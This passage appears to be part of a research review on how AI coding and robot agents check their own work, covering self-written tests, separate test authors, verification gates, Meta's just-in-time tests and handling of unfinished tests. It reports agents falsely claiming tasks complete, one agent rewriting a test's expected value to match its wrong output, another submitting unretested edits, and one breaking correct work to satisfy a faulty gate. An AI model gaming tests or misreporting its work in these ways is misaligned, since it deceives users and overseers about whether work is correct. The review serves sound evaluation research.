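Using a second model does not by itself make checking reliable. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The wrong implementations were hard cases, because the agents that wrote them had already submitted them as complete. Agent-as-a-Verifier got better results with a single model in every role, but the model worked out the requirements without seeing the solution and had to support each verdict with evidence. Separating the roles this way reduces, but does not remove, the risk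 that the test and the work share an error.

### Training smaller models to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also tried to teach smaller models to check and repair their own work. Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate complete records of a stronger model, the teacher, solving tasks. The student then learns how to repair the teacher's mistakes, which may not resemble its own.

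Their method, *Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation*, divides each run between the two models. The student works until it has a complete candidate solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, with temporary instructions to check the candidate against the task, repair any error and check again. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official test. They then delete the temporary instructions and train the student to reproduce only the teacher's part, with the student's earlier work as context.

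For each student model, they compared this method with full imitation on the same 7,400 to 7,600 training tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over three runs. None of the training tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, so that column shows whether the training made the student models worse at a different kind of work.

| Student | Training | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
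|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 26.6 | 62.0 |
| | Full imitation | 27.7 | 36.1 |
| | Checking and repair | 36.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 46.4 | 70.5 |
| | Full imitation | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| | Checking and repair | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 38.2 | 65.7 |
| | Full imitation | 45.3 | 53.5 |
| | Checking and repair | 49.8 | 70.0 |

The new method gave the best results on Terminal-Bench for all three students, and it avoided the large losses that full imitation caused on SWE-bench Verified.

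To test whether the student's own mistakes matter, the researchers trained the 9B model on the teacher's checks and repairs of candidates from different models. It solved 33.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when the candidates were its own and 29.2% when they were the teacher's. Scores varied by 1.4 and 2.4 points between runs, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Better checking and repair account for only part of the improvement. Scores on Terminal-Bench rose by an average of 12.7 points, with 7.2 points coming from work after the first candidate and 5.5 from better first candidates. Luo and colleagues have not settled why the first candidates improved, since the training covered only the later part of each run. The trained models wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as before, but they needed fewer turns and so reread the growing conversation less often. On tasks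 that all versions could solve, their total token use fell by 0.3% to 22.4%.

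## When the test repeats the agent's misunderstanding

The main objection to letting an agent test its own work is that an agent that misreads the request can produce both faulty work and a test that the work passes. As Sion and April describe it, the agent interprets the specification, writes the program and the tests from that interpretation, and repairs the program until the tests pass. If the interpretation is wrong, the program passes the tests even though neither matches the specification.

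In the drawer task, suppose the agent thinks closing the drawer is just tidying up afterward. It writes a success condition that checks only the cube, then writes two tests of that condition.

| Cube | Drawer | Result the test requires | Result the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Fully open | Success | No success |
| On the table | Closed | No success | No success |

The faulty condition passes both tests. The first one sets up the situation that would expose the error, but requires the wrong result. (In confirmatory self-testing, by contrast, the agents never tried the revealing case.) More tests would probably pass too, because the agent would work out each required result from the same misreading. If someone later corrects the success condition, the first test will fail, and an agent that trusts it might undo the correction.

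### How many errors get through

A small model with assumed numbers shows how much this matters. It has three quantities:

- d is the share of tasks that the agent misconfigures.
- s is the share of those misconfigured tasks in which the test repeats the misreading.
- c is the share of misconfigured tasks that a test catches when it doesn't repeat the misreading.

A test that repeats the misreading always passes the faulty work. Any other test passes it with probability 1 − c. The share of all tasks that are misconfigured and still pass is therefore

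d × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

Suppose an agent misconfigures 100 of 1,000 tasks, and tests that don't repeat its misunderstanding catch 90% of the errors. If no test repeats the misunderstanding, 10 misconfigured tasks pass, or 1% of all tasks. If the tests for half of the misconfigured tasks repeat it, those 50 tasks pass, and so do 5 of the other 50 because their tests miss the error. In total, 5.5% of all tasks are misconfigured but pass.

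| Tests that repeat the misreading (s) | Errors that get through if c = 90% | Errors that get through if c = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When half the tests repeat the misreading, making the other tests almost perfect barely helps. Halving the number of shared misreadings helps much more. The studies below suggest what raises or lowers s, but none measures it directly.

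### Separately written programs that fail together

One might expect s to be close to zero if someone else writes the test. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. Some also proposed testing two such programs by comparing their outputs, without working out the correct answers. Both ideas depend on the programs rarely making the same mistake.

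Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

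Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program that measures the angle at one of the points should answer yes if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and which they had corrected.

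Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using five agent harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed on the million inputs | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
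| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents' most common mistake was again geometric. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but not one that two share.

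Both experiments concern programs, not tests. Their findings apply best to tests that recompute the expected result, because such a test is in effect a second program for the same task.

### Writing the tests first

An agent can also pick up an error from its own code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models and three sets of Python problems. They asked each model for ten solutions to every problem and kept only those that ran but gave wrong answers. They then dropped solutions that failed more than half of the reference tests, because those faults were too easy to find, and selected the remaining fault that was hardest to find for each problem.

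Each model then wrote tests in two ways. In one, it continued the conversation in which it had received the problem and written the faulty code. In the other, it started a new conversation and saw only the problem. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the problem alone. The tests from the new conversation detected more faults for all five models, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

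The model above would produce a fall from 25% to 14% if seeing the code made about 44% of the tests repeat the error. This estimate is rough, because some tests written from the problem alone may also have repeated the error, and not every fault in the code was a misreading.

In another comparison, the models wrote tests in new conversations from the problem, the code, or both. Adding the code to the problem lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Then removing the problem lowered it by only another 1.9 points, so a model that can see the code seems to make little use of the problem.

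The tests written after the code were not noticeably fewer or less thorough, and with both methods they ran more than 95% of the lines on average. Tests written from the problem alone often exercised the faulty behavior less but detected more faults, which suggests that the tests differed mainly in the results they required. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a series of questions, didn't close the gap. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives the same explanation: a model can mistake faulty behavior for intended behavior and write a test that requires it.

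This is good evidence for hiding the code from whoever writes the tests, but weaker evidence for writing the tests before the code. The tests-first method also used a new conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one agent wrote the tests and then the code in a single conversation. If that agent had already misread the drawer request, it would write the misreading into both the tests and the code.

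### A separate author

A second agent that hasn't seen the work is free of the first agent's reasoning, even if both use the same model. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robotics benchmark, shows how much a new look at the evidence can reveal. Two agents controlled simulated robots in 30 tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or finding a fake coin with a balance. The agents decided when they had finished, and a separate program judged the result.

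| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognized | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look at the scene | 69.7% | 92.1% |

On 23 of the tasks, the fresh judge, a model, saw only the last camera frames the agent had received. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent, in a new context, so the agent had both the evidence and the ability to interpret it.

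These were mostly failures to look properly, not misreadings of the request. The judge may also have done better because its job was to examine the frames, rather than because it was separate. The figures cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a true one.

Bai and colleagues added generic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. These checks agreed with people's judgments 88.6% of the time, but reporting failed actions to the agent left its success rate at 73.3%. The checks covered only single actions, and a robot can complete every grasp without completing the task.

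Sion and April tested separate authorship more directly, in an experiment whose main hypotheses they registered in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services and wrote tests for them. The same model then wrote further tests in a new context, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers compared the two sets of tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault.

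The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the separate author's tests detected 95.4%. The separate author's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two did equally well on 34. The tests that the separate author wrote before seeing the code were enough for most of its detections.

This doesn't show that a separate test author avoids shared misreadings, because the builder didn't misread the task. Every service it delivered was correct, but its tests left out some subtle cases that its code handled properly. Agent-as-a-Verifier also separates the roles, but its results don't isolate the effect of doing so.

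The separation works only if the second agent gets the original request. If it reads the first agent's summary, code or tests, it can adopt the same misreading.

### A different model

Two copies of a model have the same training, so they might misread a request in the same way even in separate conversations. The evidence that using a model from another company helps is weak. When Sion and April replaced the separate same-model test author with GPT-5.5, its tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. The same-model author did better than GPT-5.5 on thirteen faults and worse on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the difference may reflect how good GPT-5.5 is at writing tests.

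In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, using different agents only slightly reduced how often programs failed on the same inputs. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety can help so little. They had 15 models judge the same true and false statements. If two models accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept it is

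p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, choosing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

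The next table puts those correlations into the formula with invented error rates. The first model accepts 20% of false statements.

| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

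A checker from the agent's own model family that is more accurate than the agent works better than one from another family that is only as accurate as the agent. But the more accurate checker can still make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two different models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models.

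### Tracing each check to the request

An agent could also link every check to the words in the request that justify it. Sion and April propose a *Verification Contract*, which lists what must be true for each requirement and what evidence would show it. A person approves the contract before the agent writes any code. For the drawer task, the contract would have one entry for the cube and one for the drawer, so a missing test of the drawer would show up as an entry without evidence.

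This remedy has no direct evidence yet. Sion and April didn't use contracts in their experiment. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition in a verifier to a requirement, but they didn't measure the effect.

Tracing is better at revealing omissions than misreadings. If an agent thinks that "largely closed" means more than half closed, it can link that phrase to a test that accepts a drawer just over half closed. The record will look complete, though a person who reads the entry may notice the mistake.

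### When the request itself is ambiguous

All these remedies depend on the request having one meaning that a careful reader could find. When it doesn't, agents can share a misreading even if they have nothing else in common.

Suppose users send 1,000 requests. No agent misreads 900 of them, which are clear. The other 100 have a usual reading and an unusual one, and the user means the unusual one. The builder and the test author each independently choose the usual reading 80% of the time, so the builder misreads 80 requests and the test author misreads 64 of those 80 in the same way. In the earlier model, s is therefore 80%, although neither agent saw the other's work.

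Each agent misreads 8% of all requests. If they misread requests at random, the test author would share only about 6 of the builder's 80 misreadings. The actual number is ten times higher because both agents' misreadings are concentrated on the same 100 requests. Knight and Leveson's suggestion about the hard parts of a problem describes the same effect.

Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because a vote among them tends to favor the usual reading. Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In this example, the builder and the test author disagree about 32 of the unclear requests.

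A version of the argument about generic suites applies here. Two users might ask for a "largely closed" drawer when only one of them would accept a 3 cm gap. If the agent delivers the same files to both, no test based only on the request and the files can be right for both users, regardless of who writes the test or whether they write it before or after the files.

A small real example comes from the repeated launch experiment, whose specification left open which of two equivalent angles to compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the limited precision that the task required, some programs disagreed with the reference program in borderline cases. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, lists ambiguous specifications among the causes of incorrect assertions.

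### Asking the user

The agent needs information outside the request to choose between two reasonable readings of it. The user can supply that information, and one experiment suggests that this works. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from Holiday Robotics, describes agents that write success conditions for simulated factory work. In the experiment, a robot had to lift a tote (a storage box) from a pallet and place it upright on a moving conveyor. Four models each wrote conditions three times, with and without asking questions first. The researchers then applied the conditions to 15 recordings whose correct verdicts they knew.

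When the models wrote the conditions without asking, only 6 of 12 passed a set of automatic checks, such as whether the task could complete without the robot doing anything. When the models could use the results to revise their work, all 12 passed. But the revisions didn't correct any of the 21 wrong verdicts on the recordings, so the conditions were no closer to what the user meant.

In the runs with questions, the same four models first asked about details such as whether the job is complete when the tote reaches the belt or only when it enters the X-ray machine, and how far the tote may tilt. They were told that it must enter the machine and may tilt by at most 10 degrees. Every condition that the researchers could assess then gave the right verdict on every recording. This evidence is promising but narrow. It covers one task, and the user was played by a program that answered from a fixed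 description. The runs with questions also included a step in which the user confirmed the proposal, so the questions alone may not explain the result.

Agents don't often ask such questions unprompted. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers for different kinds of user, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of the tasks that involved finding information. Across the whole benchmark, all the models together asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated.

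The benefit of clarification may also depend on what is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but only about 3 when a constraint is.

Asking the user to check the finished test is less reliable. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions that a language model had written for short functions. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't improve their accuracy overall, and poor explanations made them more confident.

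A question about a concrete case may be easier to answer than a question about code. An agent could ask, "Should the task count as done if the drawer is still open 3 cm?" The user could answer without reading the test, and the answer would supply the limit missing from the request. Kaufman and colleagues didn't test such questions, so their advantage over showing the code is still an inference.

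## What a generated test should be allowed to decide

A generated test can be wrong, so a developer has to decide what happens when a candidate fails it. If the harness already runs a fixed suite, the developer can use the generated test in three ways.

| Use | What happens when the test fails | Effect of a false rejection | Effect of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | The harness blocks delivery | The user doesn't get correct work | The user gets wrong work |
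| **Warning** | The agent or the user looks again | Someone spends time on correct work, and the agent may break it | Nobody takes a second look |
| **Lasting addition** | The test joins the suite and can fail later work too | The error recurs until someone corrects the test | The error recurs in the same way |

### The cost of a gate

Suppose agents finish 100 candidates, 80 of them correct, and a gate delivers only those that pass a generated test. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in VerifierBench's common harness, wrote verifiers that accepted 67.4% of correct candidates and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones. The table applies those rates to this batch and to one in which 95 of the 100 candidates are correct.

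| | 80 of 100 correct | 95 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work delivered | 54 | 64 |
| Correct work blocked | 26 | 31 |
| Wrong work delivered | 1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong work blocked | 19 | 5 |
| **Share of blocked work that is correct** | **58%** | **87%** |

In the first mix, the gate cuts the share of delivered work that is wrong from 20% to 2%. But it also blocks 26 correct candidates to stop 19 wrong ones, so it is worth having only if delivering a wrong result is at least 1.4 times as bad as withholding a correct one. In the second mix, that threshold rises to about 6.5 times. The case for the gate weakens as the agent improves, even though the test is the same. A gate may still make sense before an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's records.

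These rates may not carry over to deployment, because Yin and colleagues constructed their candidates and real mistakes may be harder to recognize. The averages also don't show that some verifiers reject every candidate for their task. With GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, a gate on a single task is therefore likely to accept nearly all correct work or none of it. When it accepts none, further attempts can't help, but a rule like HARBOR's, which refers the problem to the user after a fixed number of retries, at least ends the loop.

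Developers can measure the rates on their own tasks by running a test in *shadow mode*, in which the harness records the verdict but doesn't act on it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) reports such a trial of a checker for finished tasks. The checker flagged 518 cases for blocking, two of them correctly (0.39%), so the developers didn't let it block.

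A gate also needs the right evidence. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations with and without gates on changes to the database. In 11.1% of the conversations without gates, agents made a change that the policy forbade, and adding gates did not reduce this rate by a statistically significant amount. In the conversations that Im traced, the gates received a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests. A generated test that relied on the same summary would have the same problem.

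### Warnings

A warning lets the agent or the user continue if the test is wrong. Its value depends on what they do next, and the command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors their checks exposed.

The coding agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when also told which test had failed. Fixing mistakes early also helps with later requests, because a request that builds on broken code fails about twice as often as one that builds on working code.

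Some checks are stricter than a warning but weaker than a gate. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check that runs before an agent changes data. If the check flags the action, the agent can correct it, ask the user for missing information, or resubmit it unchanged if it believes the action is right. After a second flag, the harness tells the agent to reply to the user instead. In *TellOnce* (2026), which turns users' corrections into lasting checks, an agent can appeal a verdict once per delivery by supplying evidence. A successful appeal releases only that output and leaves the rule in place.

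An appeal can save correct work that a test wrongly failed, but an overconfident agent can also use one to get wrong work accepted. Requiring evidence for the appeal should make that harder.

When a warning goes to a person, false alarms cost attention. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI and give a formula for the value of a comment:

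P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The same formula can apply to a failed test. Suppose a correct warning saves 60 minutes, checking any warning takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. In the first gate example, 42% of rejections were right, so a warning saves 0.42 × 60 − 5 − 0.58 × 10 ≈ 14 minutes on average. In the second, only 13% were right, so a warning wastes about 6 minutes on average.

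Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that people may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

### Meta's just-in-time tests

In February 2026, Meta described tests that a language model writes for a single code change, just before the change goes into the company's software. Meta doesn't keep these tests in its codebase, and people get involved only when a test appears to have caught a bug. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* set out the problem a year earlier.

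Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, explain how the system works. It runs overnight on changes that another model has flagged as high-risk:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, its title and its summary.
2. The model lists mistakes that a programmer could make while trying to achieve that purpose.
3. The system plants each mistake in the old version of the code.
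4. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the version with the planted mistake.
5. It runs those tests on the real change. Any test that fails there is a possible catch.

A failure shows that the behavior has changed, but the programmer may have intended the change. This method found a possible catch in 49 of 617 code changes (7.9%). A simpler method that treats the change itself as the planted mistake found one in 26 of 654 (4.0%).

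Two kinds of filter then check for false alarms. One is a set of rules that detects common faults, such as a test that requires a function to run a certain number of times or one that fails because a web server was down. The other is a group of language models that judge how likely the change in behavior is to be unintended. Discarding the possible catches with the lowest scores reduced human reviewers' work by about 70%.

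Engineers first get a short message that describes the change in behavior, such as a condition that used to be true and is now false, with a question about whether they expected it. They can dismiss the message within a few minutes if they did, or look at the test if the change surprises them.

In September and October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about changes the tests had flagged. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. If the tests had blocked changes automatically, they would have held up 33 other changes to stop those eight. Answering a question about the change took each engineer only a few minutes. People had chosen which catches to report, so the share of real bugs would probably be lower without that selection. The paper doesn't report how many bugs the tests missed.

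The method needs an old version whose behavior is mostly right, so it suits changes to existing software. An agent that builds the drawer task from scratch has no old version to compare with.

### Keeping a generated test

Most of the tests that Meta's system writes pass on the code change (7,987 of 8,797 in one month). Becker and colleagues suggest keeping some of these passing tests to guard against later mistakes, but keeping one is risky if the code it passed on was wrong.

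Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this risk on 145 past changes to three Python projects. They planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behavior, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the faults. Most test generators discard tests that fail on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that exposed the faults.

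After the last change in the study, between 83% and 91% of the bad tests still needed the fault in order to pass. If a programmer fixes such a fault, the test fails, and the programmer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. These percentages are for code that already contains a hidden fault, so they would be lower across ordinary changes.

A suite that serves every task can't include a test that requires a closed drawer, since some users may allow any drawer position. Developers can add a check that holds for every task, such as the one for an empty video. They can also keep a task-specific test for when someone repeats the request, but the starting state may be different then.

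### The same instruction in a different state

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens in that case, using 97 tasks on copies of four web services: the project tracker Linear, the chat service Slack, the file store Box, and a calendar. An agent writes a program that reads the service's data from before and after the work and checks whether the task is complete.

The main experiment used 48 tasks, each with three starting states. The first was the state in which the agent wrote the program. The second differed only in data unrelated to the task. The third differed in something the task depends on, such as which user a name refers to. The instruction and the program stayed the same across all three. DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro each wrote two programs per task, or 96 per model.

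The researchers ran every program on correct and incorrect outcomes. They also replayed a decision that was right in the original state but wrong in the changed one, so a program should reject it.

| Programs out of 96 | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Judged every ordinary outcome correctly in the original state | 89 | 83 |
| Judged every ordinary outcome correctly in the changed state | 83 | 81 |
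| Also rejected the replayed decision | 82 | 79 |
| New programs written for the changed state that did all of this | 82 | 86 |

Unrelated changes didn't affect the verdicts. Most programs also handled the relevant changes correctly, and many of those that failed had been faulty from the start. By this measure, Flash's new programs did no better than the old ones. Pro's new programs did somewhat better, but their average accuracy on the ordinary outcomes wasn't significantly different.

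**The programs that stopped working** had usually hard-coded a value they should have looked up. One Linear task asks the agent to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. In the original state that status was "Active", and one of Pro's programs required that value. Another compared the status before and after the agent's work. Both programs gave the right verdicts in the original state, so testing in that state couldn't reveal the difference. When the plot started as "Dormant", the first program rejected agents that correctly kept that status and accepted one that changed it to "Active".

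A different error appeared in a Box task about collecting certain data files. A program judged all 12 ordinary outcomes correctly, but it didn't check inside one kind of nested list, so it accepted a replayed decision that left out a required file.

Ning and colleagues then used Pro's programs as gates on 22 tasks, each with a changed starting state. They saved 44 agent runs at two points, partway through and when the agent had finished, and continued from each point under different policies. Under one policy, the agent received the same neutral message twice, asking it to continue checking and to preserve valid work. Under another, the work had to pass the program's check before delivery, and the agent had up to two chances to continue after a rejection.

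The finished work was already correct in 42 of 44 runs. The neutral message preserved all 42, while the gate delivered 33 correct results. The numbers of correct deliveries were the same from the partway points. Across both sets, the gate withheld 17 results, 13 of them correct.

In one case, the gate led the agent to break correct work. The agent had assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the program had stored the identity of an earlier team and rejected the work. The agent then moved two issues to the earlier team and the program accepted the change, so the user would have received the wrong result.

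The rejection message contained only the fact that the check hadn't accepted the outcome, so a gate that gave reasons might do better. Any warning should still be compared with asking the agent to check again, which takes less work than writing a test. The results also suggest trying a program in a second state before relying on it. Of the 33 programs with no errors on the ordinary outcomes in the changed state, 32 led to correct delivery from both saved points, compared with one of the 11 programs that had an error.

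### Unfinished tests

A test that crashes, runs out of time or lacks the data it needs gives no information about whether the work is correct, so both "pass" and "fail" would be misleading. Suppose a test can't run on 10 candidates, eight of which are correct. If the harness counts all 10 as passes, it delivers two wrong results as tested work. If it counts them as failures, it rejects eight correct ones and sends the agent to look for faults in the candidates instead of the test.

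GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing code, runs automatic checks before a change joins a project, but it treats skipped checks inconsistently. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't block the change, even if the job was required. But according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, when a whole workflow (a set of jobs) is skipped, its checks stay "Pending" and block the change.

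A third verdict for undecided cases avoids both errors. The verifiers in Veritas, by Zhang and colleagues, can abstain, and the programs in AgentProofBench can return "Unknown", with a separate label for crashes. The harness still has to handle these outcomes correctly. In one AgentProofBench run, a lost connection left the gate without a verdict, and the gate withheld a correct result. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which agents report work as done, partial or blocked. The program that coordinates them must not treat a timeout as a final result or continue past work reported as blocked.

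The test also has to report when it didn't finish. If a verifier catches its own crash and returns "fail", the harness has no way to detect that the check never finished. VerifierBench counts such a result as a valid verdict, so some of the false rejections in its scores may come from unfinished tests.

For a task with several requirements, the overall verdict can be "fail" if any check finds a violation, "pass" if every check passes, and "unresolved" otherwise. If the cube test passes and the drawer test crashes, the harness should report that the cube requirement holds and that the drawer requirement remains unchecked. It can then repair and rerun the drawer test, or let the user decide whether to accept the work.

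A verdict also no longer applies once the work changes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found 15 cases in which an agent edited its program after testing and submitted the new version without rerunning the tests. Only the old version had passed, so the verdict on the submitted one should have been "unresolved".

### Computing cost and the fixed suite

A generated test costs more to write than to run, so its average cost per use falls as the harness reuses it. Ning and colleagues compared their programs with a model that judges each result afresh. Writing a program cost about 2 cents with Flash and 8 cents with Pro, and a typical program became cheaper than the model after judging 12 results with Flash or 10 with Pro. Once written, Flash's programs took 0.6 seconds per result, compared with 21 seconds for a fresh judgment.

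A fresh judgment may therefore be better for a request that comes only once. With Flash, fresh judgments were also more accurate than the programs on ordinary finished work, at 99% compared with 92% when correct and wrong results count equally. But on tasks where the agent had to handle a whole collection of items, fresh judgments accepted 32% of wrong results, while the programs accepted only 4%. Meta limits its costs by testing only high-risk changes and using spare computers at night.

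A fixed suite is easy to rerun and at least partly independent of the agent, so passing it is a good minimum requirement for the agent's work. A generated test can add a reason to check the work again, but passing it can't cancel a failure in the fixed suite.

The evidence on agents' own tests supports this rule. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a pass on a coding agent's own tests was weakest as evidence after an earlier mistake, when checking mattered more. When an agent had failed the hidden tests at one stage and its own tests passed at the end of the next, that next stage passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time.

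An agent that can edit its tests can also weaken them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a deformed material. Its test contained the correct expected value, but its program gave a different one. The agent replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program's output. The revised tests passed, but the program failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

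The floor therefore works only if the agent can't edit or remove the fixed tests in it. Those tests can be wrong too. An agent that finds a fault in one should be able to report it with evidence, but a person should decide whether to change the test.
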